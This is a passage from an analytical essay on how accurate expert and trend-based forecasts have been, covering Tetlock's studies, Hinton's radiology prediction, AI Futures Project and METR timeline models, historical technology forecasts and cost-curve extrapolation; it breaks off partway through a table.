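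In Tetlock's study, the people who matched the specialists were other highly educated professionals. Undergraduates, whom Tetlock also tested, did much worse than either group. The study therefore doesn't prove that experts know nothing, though people often summarize it that way, and even Kahneman and Klein write that Tetlock's experts were no better than "untrained readers of newspapers". The economist Bryan Caplan added in 2007 that Tetlock had deliberately left out questions that experts would find too easy. This made experts look closer to chance, since they would have comfortably beaten random guessing on those questions. On Caplan's reading, the study shows that experts are overconfident about hard questions, not that they know no more than the public.

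Tetlock has complained about the summaries too. In *Superforecasting* (2015), written with the journalist Dan Gardner, he explained that experts beat chance on questions about the next year, but their accuracy fell toward chance at three to five years.

Kahneman and Klein conclude that long-term political forecasting is impossible. They imagine that the fertilized eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had all been female. The twentieth century would surely have been very different, but they doubt that anyone can know how. The foxes' results suggest that "impossible" is too strong, at least for the shorter of Tetlock's horizons, because the foxes were better at telling which events would happen. In an environment with no valid cues, a cautious forecaster could still outscore a bold one by staying close to the base rate, but could not be better at telling which events would happen.

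Dismissing every hedgehog would also be a mistake. Hedgehogs predicted dramatic changes more often, so they were sometimes right about a change that foxes had thought unlikely, though they also raised many false alarms. A forecaster whose one big idea is that AI will soon speed up its own development could be right too. Tetlock's results are a reason to discount that forecaster's confidence, but they concern politics and economics and cannot show whether this idea is a false alarm.

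### What Hinton got wrong about radiologists

Hinton's forecast about radiologists shows how an expert can carry confidence from one question to another. In Toronto in late 2016, he said, "People should stop training radiologists now," and compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff but has not yet looked down. He called it completely obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, then added that it might take ten. Most people who quote him leave out the second figure, but the ten-year deadline also passed, in late 2026.

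He was partly right about the technology. Deena Mousa reported in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025) that US regulators had cleared more than 700 AI models for radiology, and that some matched or beat radiologists on test images. But many of these models detect only one condition in one type of scan, and they often do worse in hospitals than in tests.

Hinton's advice about training radiologists was much less successful. Mousa found that in 2025 American residency programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology, and radiologists' average pay was 48% higher than in 2015. A study she cites found that radiologists spent only 36% of their working time interpreting images. Hinton told *The New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only the analysis of images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

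By 2016 Hinton had spent decades training neural networks and seeing which ones worked, so his sense that they would become good at reading images was based on plenty of feedback. He had no similar experience of how hospitals adopt new tools, yet he sounded equally confident about both. A listener could reasonably have believed him about what neural networks would be able to do while asking someone else what would happen to radiologists' jobs. He may still turn out to be right about the direction of change, but a medical student who took his advice in 2016 would have given up a well-paid career in a field that was short of staff.

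### Judgment inside an explicit model

Forecasters can rely less on intuition by using a formula, and in some fields there is good evidence for doing so. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared experts with mechanical rules. The rules were more accurate in 63 studies, the experts in 8, and 65 showed no difference. In an earlier experiment, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg built a statistical model of how each of 29 clinicians made diagnoses. Nearly every model diagnosed new patients more accurately than the clinician it imitated. The models applied the clinicians' own judgment, but did so the same way every time.

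Such rules need a measurable outcome, a body of similar cases, and conditions that don't change too quickly. A bank can fit a formula to thousands of past loans, but there is no set of past AGI arrivals to use in the same way, so anyone who models AGI's arrival has to fill many of the gaps with judgment.

In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project introduced its current model and explained that its members' overall views rest only partly on it. The post describes the weighing of many separate arguments as "intuition". Some of the model's inputs also depend on judgment. The model has 33 parameters, according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). One of them sets whether each doubling in the length of task that AI can handle comes more easily than the last, and changing it alone could move the arrival of an "automated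 coder" from 2028 to 2049.

An automated coder is AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. He did so partly because of new data, as the project had switched to a newer version of METR's measurements. But he also did so because he had cut the length of task he required of an automated coder from three years to one. He could not have tested which length was right, since nobody had built an automated coder.

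In August the AI Futures Project added a method that depends less on that choice. It starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so the method tracks the uplift minus 1 and assumes that this quantity keeps doubling at a steady rate. If uplift is u today, an automated coder needs uplift U, and each doubling takes d months, the wait in months is

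d × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1)).

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, 5 months per doubling, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. These give a wait of 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, and a forecast of May 2028. Changing one estimate at a time shows how much the date depends on each.

| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
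| Doubling time of 3.6 months | November 2027 |
| Required uplift of 32 | September 2028 |
| Present uplift of 1.04 | April 2030 |

All these values come from the project's own discussion. Kokotajlo took 1.04 from a METR study that METR itself thought was biased downward, and he treated it as roughly the lowest plausible figure for present uplift. The doubling time of about 3.6 months comes from surveys of Anthropic's staff. Kokotajlo chose five months instead because he was partly deferring to Eli Lifland and to another AI researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, whose "subjective sense" was that doubling took longer. In this example, trusting two colleagues' intuition adds about six months to the forecast.

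The project also tried a method based on AI companies' revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates for the automated coder. Kokotajlo found this striking and became slightly more confident. But he had chosen the parameters for all three, so by Goldman's test their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The project's members acknowledged that they might have been unconsciously confirming what they already believed. They tried not to look at the results while choosing their parameters, although Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift model before he set his.

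The forecasters used their judgment again after running the model, this time to adjust its results. Brendan Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 was too confident, so he lowered it to 60%. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for undiscovered mistakes. He had done the same with the project's earlier model, which gave December 2028 for a similar but somewhat more demanding milestone, while his own median was 2030. By August he thought 2030 looked more accurate. If so, his rough allowance for unknown errors had improved the forecast, but the milestone had not yet arrived and he was assessing his own prediction.

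### The surprise of November 2026

Three months later, the project's forecasts moved sharply in the other direction. Lifland and colleagues used METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed to calculate that AI was responsible for a 1.7-fold speed-up. Even the most aggressive of their model-based forecasts in August, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

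Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027, according to a statement that Zvi quotes. Kokotajlo, who in August gave even odds that it would arrive before 2029, now also thinks 2027 is likely. The group also used several simple extrapolations, including one of the recent trend in AI's research taste, and most gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. When the group kept only the runs of their full model that matched the new estimate, the median was February 2027. The median was later when they also required the runs to match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 times in May.

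These forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown, and their evidence has serious limits, most of which Lifland and colleagues acknowledge. They published in a hurry and warned that the modelling might contain errors. They also looked for reasons why their model had been so wrong but reached no strong conclusions. Staff surveys may exaggerate how much AI helps. METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration of 1.3 to 3 times, and at the bottom of that range the August model would have had much less to explain. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, said the debate urgently needs more and better concrete evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

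If METR's central estimate is right, deferring to respected colleagues misled Kokotajlo. Greenblatt was one of the two people whose intuition had led him to lengthen his estimate of the doubling time. Zvi reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. This speedup is a different quantity from coding uplift, but forecasts of both depend on how quickly AI becomes useful to researchers. Greenblatt knew the subject as well as almost anyone outside the AI companies, but like everyone else, he had little practice at predicting how fast AI would accelerate its own development, because it had never done so on this scale.

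The project's members work under better conditions than Tetlock's experts did. They publish numbers, revise them every few months and compare their old scenario with events, so they get feedback on intermediate steps long before AGI arrives. However, much of this feedback comes from AI companies' own surveys and partly redacted data, and evidence from other sources can conflict with it. Naam calculates that between June and October the length of real tasks that AI could complete inside OpenAI grew far more slowly than the *AI 2027* scenario implied. Zvi, who shares most of the group's worries, still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

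The group should learn by the end of 2027 whether its judgment was good, unless governments or companies agree to the pause its members are calling for. With a pause, the forecast's main condition would no longer hold, so nobody could score it.

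## How accurate have long-range technology forecasts been?

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI yet, but the deadlines have passed for hundreds of older forecasts about other technologies. Some of the most famous come from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener. Kahn was a nuclear strategist who became the leading futurist of his day. He and Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century.

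For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Richard Albright asked eight technologists and futurists to grade Kahn and Wiener's 100 forecasts. Grades ran from 1 ("Bingo"), for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that made the judges wonder what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. About 45 of the forecasts had an average grade of 2 or better, which Albright counted as accurate. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Luke Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that the top grades went to forecasts such as cheap worldwide communication, widespread business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to homes. The judges were least impressed by the forecasts of human hibernation, missile defence and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

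Kahn and Wiener were right 45% of the time, which might be respectable for forecasts this bold, but they had been much more confident than that. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates behind the list. Muehlhauser considered whether they meant something weaker, but decided against it because the book has a second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations, with odds between five to one against and five to one in favour (17% to 83%). If Kahn and Wiener thought the main list was more likely, they must have given each of its forecasts a probability above 83%.

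Their Brier score would have been terrible. Suppose they gave every forecast a 90% chance and 45% came true. The average is then

0.45 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.55 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.45.

Someone who said 50% every time would have scored better, at 0.25. Kahn and Wiener could reply that their book includes a disclaimer that they didn't mean to predict any particular aspect of the future. But a reader in 1967 who took "very likely" at face value would have been badly misled.

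Other people who graded the book scored it no higher. The futurist Andy Hines went through the same 100 forecasts and judged that 49% had clearly come true by 2000. He thought another 25% had come close, so his figure would have been 74% if he had counted near misses. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, checked 32 forecasts from the book and counted 12 successes, or 37.5%.

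### Why one study found 76% and another 25%

Forecasts of military technology seem to have done much better. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) collected 81 statements from five 1990s sources about what would exist by roughly 2020. The sources included a think-tank report, a magazine article and a thriller by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists graded the statements, and the average score was 0.76, where 1 means entirely true.

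Transport experts seem to have done much worse. According to a 2026 study of Japanese Delphi surveys by Sukhayl Niyazov and colleagues, their accuracy was no higher than about 25%. In a Delphi survey, experts answer over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing what the others said.

A third group of researchers judged forecasts by their dates. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's time span on either side of the predicted year. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 would succeed if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, later used the same test on 435 forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead.

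| Study | Forecasts | Years ahead | Graders and test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations from Kahn and Wiener | 33 | Eight judges; average grade of 2 or better | About 45% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 statements on ground warfare | About 20–30 | Ten army scientists; partial credit | 0.76 |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology forecasts | 11 or more | The researchers; date within 30% of the time span | 14% |
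| Mullins | 435 forecasts on technology, population, the economy and other subjects | 10 or more | Her research team; date within 30% of the time span | 35% |
| Niyazov and colleagues | Japanese expert surveys on transport | Medium and long term | The researchers; strict hits | At most about 25% |

The table does not show that military writers forecast three times as well as transport experts. The most obvious difference between the two studies is that Kott and Perconti gave partial credit, but this had little effect on their result. The army scientists' final grades were all or nothing for 71 of the 81 statements, and counting only statements that scored above one half as correct lowers the result from 76% to 73%.

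Kott and Perconti's definition of success probably matters more. They counted a technology as having arrived if, in any technologically developed country, a finished system had passed its tests, a company offered it for sale, or anyone was using it, even experimentally. They chose this test because armies often don't buy a weapon until they need it. Transport forecasts are harder to get right when they depend on what customers buy. Alexey Sukharev, who co-wrote the transport study, suggests in HSE's account that experts struggled to tell which of several similar technologies would win commercially, as with battery and hydrogen cars. Toyota has sold a hydrogen car since 2014, so a forecast that such cars would exist by 2020 would get full marks under Kott and Perconti's definition. A forecast that they would replace petrol cars by then would be wrong under any definition.

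Kott and Perconti also left out statements that were too vague to grade or were about technologies too secret to check. Leaving out the vague statements could have raised or lowered the measured accuracy, because nobody knows how many of them would have come true. They also removed caveats, changing "X is possible if research goes well" to "X will be available", which could make a careful forecaster look less accurate.

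Leeway on dates can determine whether a forecast counts as a hit. In 1972 a forecaster predicted that the air would contain 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2000. The concentration was about 370 in 2000 and reached 380 around 2005. A strict grader would call this a miss, but the 30% rule counts it as a hit because it allows a forecast made 28 years ahead to be up to eight years late. A grader who gives partial credit might award 0.8, since the concentration rose by about four-fifths of the predicted amount.

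Researchers can get different results even with the same scoring rule. Kott and Perconti report that Fye and colleagues found accuracy fell from 38–39% for forecasts up to ten years ahead to 14% for longer ones. Mullins found no such decline. The success rate in her study was 34% at ten years and 36% beyond twenty, and 37% for technology alone. She used a different set of documents, which may be enough to explain the difference. The rule also allows a larger error in years for longer forecasts, since a thirty-year forecast can be off by nine years and a ten-year forecast by only three.

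### How accurate was Ray Kurzweil?

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made 147 predictions about 2009 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), by his own count. He graded them himself in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups make up 86% of the total, a figure his admirers often repeat.

Even the number of predictions is open to dispute. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* describes an earlier assessment of the same book, in which Kurzweil counted 108 predictions and called 102 of them (94%) entirely or essentially correct. A grader can treat a paragraph about the future of computers as one prediction or five, and a good guess that is split into five counts five times.

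Independent graders were much harsher. The researcher Stuart Armstrong recruited volunteers to assess Kurzweil's predictions for 2009, and reported in *Assessing Kurzweil* that 42% of their verdicts were true or weakly true and 46% were false or weakly false. A second group of volunteers' verdicts were 30% true and 57% false. The programmer Dan Luu put Kurzweil's accuracy at 7%.

The gap between 86% and 7% reflects different predictions as well as different scoring rules, because Luu graded a list from Wikipedia rather than the 147 predictions that Kurzweil graded. The volunteers' figures are more comparable to Kurzweil's, and they are still less than half of his. One reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* pointed out that "X is Y" could mean that X is always Y, usually Y, or Y at least once. Kurzweil admitted to Fortune (2017) that he had been wrong to expect self-driving cars by 2009, but experimental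 cars had driven themselves around a mock city in a 2007 competition, so a lenient enough grader could have counted that prediction as correct.

Comparing scores from similar graders is more informative. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that volunteers later rated only 24% of Kurzweil's predictions for that year true or weakly true, and 67% false or weakly false. His accuracy seems to have dropped by almost half when he forecast twenty years ahead instead of ten, though much of the drop came from his enthusiasm for virtual reality. For example, he expected phone calls to routinely include three-dimensional images that could fool someone into thinking the caller was in the room.

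Like Kurzweil, the other futurists Luu could grade did poorly. He took his sample from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. Michio Kaku, a physicist who popularizes science, scored 3%, and the business futurist Patrick Dixon scored 10%. Luu contrasts them with people who knew a field deeply, such as the programmer Steve Yegge, who scored 50% on predictions about his own industry. This is some evidence that knowing a field helps. But Luu picked Yegge and the other successful forecasters from memory, as he acknowledges, so he was more likely to pick people whose predictions were already famous for being right.

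### Missing probabilities and missing baselines

Bryan Caplan, the economist who criticized the usual reading of Tetlock's study, got the best score in Luu's comparison, 100%. Caplan mostly bets against other people's rash predictions, and his own are very conservative. He may be an excellent judge of which predictions are rash, but his score isn't evidence that he knows more about the future than Yegge does, because anyone can score 100% by predicting only what is almost certain to happen.

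This is one of the main reasons Muehlhauser, in a 2019 review for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, concluded that the historical record provides little evidence about whether long-range forecasting is feasible. A success rate is meaningful only when compared with a baseline. Tetlock could use random guessing as his baseline because each of his questions had a fixed set of possible answers. That doesn't work for a forecast such as "pervasive business use of computers". A researcher could have asked a group of educated people in 1967 to estimate the likelihood of each of Kahn and Wiener's innovations, but nobody did. Without such a poll, nobody can tell whether a 45% success rate shows foresight.

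Kott and Perconti describe a small study of mental health care forecasts that had a baseline for comparison. In 1981, researchers listed 18 possible developments, of which nine were expected to happen by 2011 and nine were not. Thirteen of the 18 predictions were right. Someone flipping a coin would do at least that well about one time in twenty, so the forecasters probably knew something. But beating chance is a low standard, and 18 predictions are too few to show how much they knew.

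Old forecasts also tend to lack probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration. A forecaster who was right half the time could have been careful or wildly overconfident. Most of the forecasters in Muehlhauser's 2019 review gave no indication of their confidence, or used words such as "likely", which mean very different things to different people. Kahn and Wiener are a partial exception, though Muehlhauser had to piece together what they meant from two passages. Kott and Perconti also lost information about confidence when they removed caveats to make statements gradable. Michael O'Hanlon, a defence analyst whose book was one of their sources, had discussed the uncertainties in his forecasts at length.

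Some forecasts are too vague to grade. In 1964, experts surveyed by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, predicted that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. This could be right or wrong, depending on whether "wide access" means thousands of people or billions. The same experts expected the military to have a lightweight personal rocket weapon by 1984. Mullins notes that the bazooka dates from 1942, so her team assumed they were misunderstanding the forecast.

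Even precise forecasts can be hard to check. Someone predicted in 1967 how many Americans would be aged 14 and over in 2000, but Mullins's team found two sources that disagreed, one of which covered only people aged 15 and over. Her team verified just 57% of the forecasts they could in principle have assessed. If the unverified forecasts differed in accuracy from the rest, her success rates are wrong by an unknown amount.

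Muehlhauser also doubts that most forecasters had much reason to be accurate. Few long-range forecasting exercises included a plan to check the results, and as far as he could tell, nobody involved in even the most famous ones ever checked them. Kahn, for example, became the leader of his profession because of a book whose predictions could not be checked until 33 years later.

These gaps make it difficult to say which kind of forecaster to trust. In Mullins's sample, forecasts that extended measured trends succeeded 48% of the time, and those based on expert opinion 16%. But all 61 of the expert forecasts in that comparison came from one document, the RAND survey of 1964, while the trend forecasts came from three others, on subjects that included city populations, agriculture and space. The difference could be due to the subjects or to the RAND survey's wording. Open Philanthropy, which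 paid for Mullins's study, warned against drawing any major conclusions from it.

Averages can also hide disagreement among forecasters. Kott and Perconti's list includes two contradictory predictions, one that an electromagnetic gun would operate on an aerial gunship and another that no such guns would be available on ground or air platforms. Knowing that military forecasts are 76% accurate on average would not have helped an army planner in the 1990s decide which author to believe. Kott and Perconti declined to compare the forecasters, partly because they thought it would be unfair to judge a novel by its accuracy.

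None of the studies penalizes forecasters for what they failed to foresee. Forecasters' scores would stay the same even if a country lost a war because of a weapon that nobody predicted. Kott and Perconti call this a profound limitation of their own work and of the field.

### Computers compared with other technologies

Three studies found that forecasts about computing and related technologies were more accurate than forecasts about other technologies. Albright sorted Kahn and Wiener's forecasts into nine fields. His judges rated about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication correct, but no more than 50% in any other field. Kott and Perconti found a similar pattern fifty years after Kahn and Wiener wrote. Statements about sensing, cyber warfare and command systems had an average accuracy score of 0.87, compared with 0.65 for statements about weapons, armour and vehicles. The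 difference between the two groups is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.004 or 0.035, depending on how half-true statements are counted). The lowest-scoring category, at 0.50, was weapons aimed at visible targets, which included airborne lasers and electromagnetic guns. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots did better than others, though they could not tell why from their data.

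Albright's explanation is that computing power was rising and its cost was falling steadily by 1967. Cheaper chips let more people experiment and find new uses, which paid for better chips. A forecaster who expected this to continue could estimate what would become affordable and when. Forecasters had no comparable trend for hibernation, so they could only guess at a date.

The pattern may partly reflect how people word their forecasts. Many developments could fulfill a forecast of "pervasive business use of computers", while a forecast of a laser that shoots down aircraft comes true only if someone builds one that works. Kurzweil's record is also a reason for caution, because most of his predictions were about information technology. He correctly expected computing to keep improving, but he also assumed that particular products, such as convincing virtual reality, would arrive on schedule.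 Forecasters seem better at predicting that computing will get cheaper and more powerful than at predicting what people will have built with it by a given year.

### Predictions of human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, found little sign that human-level AI belongs with the technologies that people forecast well, even though it depends on computing. They used a database of 95 predictions, going back to 1950, of when a machine would match human cognitive performance. They classed 62 as coming from experts in relevant fields and 33 as coming from others, such as journalists and writers. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, taking the midpoint if the author had given a range.

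In Armstrong and Sotala's database of AI predictions, experts often disagreed by fifty years or more. They most often predicted that AI would arrive in 16 to 25 years; 34% of experts chose this range, as did 39% of non-experts. Fifteen predictions had already failed, and these had a similar spread. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that nobody in the database stood out as an expert on the timing of AI.

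Armstrong and Sotala found little support for the popular theory that researchers predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they tested fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. They thought a better explanation was that researchers predict AI in twenty years because that is soon enough to make their work seem important, but far enough away that nobody will prove them wrong during their careers.

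The study doesn't measure accuracy, however. Eighty of the 95 predictions had not failed by 2012, so it was too early to tell whether experts were more accurate. Two groups can give a similar range of dates even if one has much better reasons. Katja Grace (2016) also published a post about an error in the paper, so the similarity between experts and non-experts is less certain than Armstrong and Sotala suggested. The experts' disagreement with one another is harder to dismiss, because if two of them differ by 50 years, at least one must be wrong by at least 25.

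Some predictions whose dates have not yet passed could still come true. A person who said "about twenty years" in 2010 was predicting AGI around 2030, close to the date that Hassabis now gives. If AGI does arrive then, that person will have been right, but may have used the same reasoning as someone who wrongly said "about twenty years" in 1970.

Armstrong and Sotala explain why steady progress in computing didn't make the arrival of AI easier to predict. They distinguish progress that takes a lot of hard work from progress that depends on a new idea. People can estimate how long hard work will take fairly well, as when a studio plans the release of a video game, but nobody knows when someone will have a new idea, such as the one needed to prove a famous conjecture. Many of the predictions in the database were based on the assumption that AI would arrive once computers matched the brain's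 processing power, but the forecasters rarely showed that no new ideas would be needed. AI forecasts made after 2022 are too recent to settle whether people have become better at predicting AI over twenty years.

### Direction and timing

Forecasters have had more success with direction than with dates. Of Kott and Perconti's 81 statements, 72 described areas where researchers had made significant progress and were still working, which they count as 89% accuracy. This test is generous, because fusion power would have passed it in every decade since the 1950s even though no fusion plant supplies electricity. Forecasters sometimes get the direction wrong too. Luu found that Alvin Toffler, who wrote *Future Shock*, tended to declare a trend important just as it was about to stop.

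Dates are much less reliable. The 30% rule gives a thirty-year forecast an 18-year window, yet about two-thirds of the long-range forecasts Mullins studied still missed. Mullins reports that forecasters were as likely to be too early as too late, and Fye and colleagues found the same. If so, adding a few years to such forecasts would not improve them. But these results leave out technologies that have not arrived, because the size of an error can be calculated only for something that has happened. Anyone who predicted those technologies was either too early or completely wrong.

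Kurzweil has pushed back his forecast for life expectancy. In 2001 he wrote that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to human life expectancy every year, so that people's expected remaining years would grow as they aged. By 2016, according to Luu, he expected this by 2029, so the date had moved back 18 years in 15 years. He may well be right that medicine will keep lengthening lives, but the error in timing matters to anyone who was already old in 2001.

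Kurzweil told Fortune that timing matters in everything "from stock investing to romance", though how much a timing error matters depends on the decision. An army that invested in sensors and drones in the 1990s would have benefited even if the technology had arrived five years late. But the medical students who heard Hinton's advice about radiology needed to know roughly when the work would disappear.

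The record also suggests how uncertain a long-range date should be. Under the 30% rule, a forecast of AGI in 2050 would count as correct if AGI arrived between about 2043 and 2057. Of the forecasts in Mullins's sample that looked more than twenty years ahead, 36% were correct by this rule. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has a median date of 2050, and its published quartiles imply a roughly 28% chance that AGI arrives between 2043 and 2057, assuming it arrives before 2100. The panel is therefore a little less sure of its date than Mullins's results would justify. That seems sensible, because her sample included forecasts of city populations, which are much easier to predict than the arrival of a machine that nobody has built.

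## Can extending a trend replace expert judgement?

In Mullins's sample of old forecasts, those that extended a measured trend succeeded three times as often as those based on expert opinion, but the two groups covered different subjects. Technology costs allow a fairer comparison because companies and governments record them every year. A researcher can set aside the later years, extend the trend from the earlier ones, and check whether the result is more accurate than what experts predicted at the time.

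### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore, a former head of the chipmaker Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Researchers have since stretched "Moore's law" into a more general claim, that a technology's cost falls by about the same percentage every year. If the cost starts at p₀, then after t years it is

p₀ × e^(μt),

where μ is negative for a technology that is getting cheaper. For computer memory chips, μ was about −0.45 over 37 years of data, so their cost fell by about 36% a year.

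Wright's law links cost to experience instead of time. It goes back to a 1936 paper on the cost of aeroplanes by Theodore Paul Wright, who looked only at how manufacturers got better at making a fixed design, according to *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016). Researchers now apply his idea to new designs as well. The law holds that cost falls by the same percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. If the first unit costs C₁, then after x units the cost is

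C₁ × x^(−b).

With b = 0.32, for example, each doubling of total production cuts the cost by 20%.

*Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) points out that both laws can hold at once. If total production x grows at a steady rate g, as e^(gt), Wright's law becomes Moore's law with μ = −bg. Their forecasts differ only when that growth speeds up or stalls. The difference also matters for policy, because a subsidy that raises production makes a technology cheaper sooner under Wright's law, while under Moore's law a government could get the same price by waiting.

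In 2013 Béla Nagy and colleagues tested these and other formulas on 62 technologies. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes their conclusion that Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law not far behind. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. The two laws' forecasts usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts. When both laws give the same forecast, the second therefore adds little evidence, just as a guru's follower adds little for Goldman's novice.

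### How large will the error be?

A cost forecast is hard to use without some idea of how far off it could be. In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), Farmer and Lafond worked out how the likely error grows. They assume that the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a constant, μ, plus a random shock, and that the shocks add up. If a shortage raises the price of a chip this year, next year's forecast starts from the higher price. Someone who fits a straight line through the data assumes instead that the price will return to the line.

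Let K be the typical size of a yearly shock, τ the number of years ahead, and m the number of past yearly changes used to estimate μ. The expected squared error, measured on the logarithm of the cost, is then roughly

K² × (τ + τ²/m).

The τ term inside the brackets comes from future shocks, which no amount of past data can remove. The τ²/m term comes from misjudging the slope. It shrinks as the record gets longer, but grows quickly as the forecast extends further ahead, because a small mistake in the slope adds to the forecast's error every year.

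In memory chips, for example, the yearly shocks had a K of 0.38, and 37 years of data give 36 yearly changes, so m is 36. For a forecast ten years ahead, τ + τ²/m is 10 + 100/36, or about 12.8. The typical error is therefore 0.38 × √12.8, or about 1.36, which is a factor of about four in either direction. The central forecast is that memory becomes 90 times cheaper in ten years, with about a two-thirds chance that the true figure is between 23 and 350 times.

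That range is wide, but on the same assumptions, the chance that memory gets no cheaper in ten years is only about one in a thousand. A forecaster with data on only five past changes would be much less certain, because τ + τ²/m rises to 30, which raises the typical error to a factor of about eight. Farmer and Lafond also found that a shock in one year tends to carry over into the next, which widens the range somewhat.

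To test the model, the researchers made 6,391 forecasts as if from various points in the past, each based on only five yearly changes and reaching up to 20 years ahead. After they adjusted for each technology's own volatility, the errors for products as different as transistors and Japanese beer followed much the same distribution. Trends sometimes broke, but not often or badly enough to make forecasting useless. The researchers could therefore attach a probability to a forecast without knowing anything about the engineering. For example, they gave solar panels a roughly 5% chance of costing as much in 2030 as in 2013.

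The choice of technologies in this test favours extrapolation. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had shown no statistically significant improvement. Nuclear power, whose cost had risen, was one of the 13. A forecaster in the 1960s could not have known to exclude it. The results show how well trends continue for technologies that turned out to improve, and a newcomer to a field has to guess whether its technology will be one of them.

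### Trends against experts on energy costs

Farmer and Lafond cite research showing that experts' forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. By contrast, *Clean technology cost projections* notes that many cost projections for solar panels and batteries are still too pessimistic. Readers therefore cannot correct experts' cost forecasts by always adjusting them in the same direction.

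In a 2021 paper in *PNAS*, Jing Meng and colleagues compared expert and model-based forecasts of energy technology costs. They collected experts' past estimates, produced the forecasts that simple models would have made from the data available at the time, and checked both against actual costs. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* reports that the models outperformed the experts. Both kinds of forecast tended to underestimate how far costs would fall.

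The models need past data, though, and a new technology doesn't have any. The geothermal paper describes a way around this that Sievert and colleagues published in 2024. They asked experts how complex a technology's design was and how much each installation had to be customized, which engineers can judge reliably, rather than what the technology would cost. They then based their forecast on how quickly costs had fallen for technologies with similar ratings. When they tried the method on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, between 83% and 100% of the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs.

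Even with good data, a forecaster has to decide how to apply the formula. *The structure of technological learning* examines this problem for electrolysers, which use electricity to make hydrogen. The forecaster must choose whether to count production worldwide or by region, and whether to treat experience as shared across all designs. The paper finds that different defensible choices lead to materially different cost forecasts, even when each doubling of production cuts costs by the same percentage.

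### Extending METR's time horizon

Nobody can plot the falling cost of AGI, so AI forecasters extend other measures. They most often use METR's 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software tasks and takes the average time of those who succeed as each task's length. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%.

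A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. Models are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. Repeating a task doesn't make it longer, so solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems still counts as a one-hour task.

METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at 11 hours and 59 minutes. Suppose someone wants to know when a model will complete a task that takes a person a working month, or 167 hours. If the horizon doubles every d days, the wait is

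d × log₂(167/11.98),

or about 3.8 doublings. The answer then depends on d. In January METR (2026) put the doubling time at 89 days for models released since 2024 and 131 days for those since 2023. Over the whole record from 2019 the pace is closer to seven months, or 207 days. The horizon would therefore reach a working month after about 11, 16 or 26 months, which means January 2027, June 2027 or April 2028.

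The starting point is uncertain too. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR wrote that "when we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". The table shows how many months after February 2026 the horizon would reach 167 hours from each starting point.

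| Doubling time | Start at 5 hours | Start at 12 hours | Start at 66 hours |
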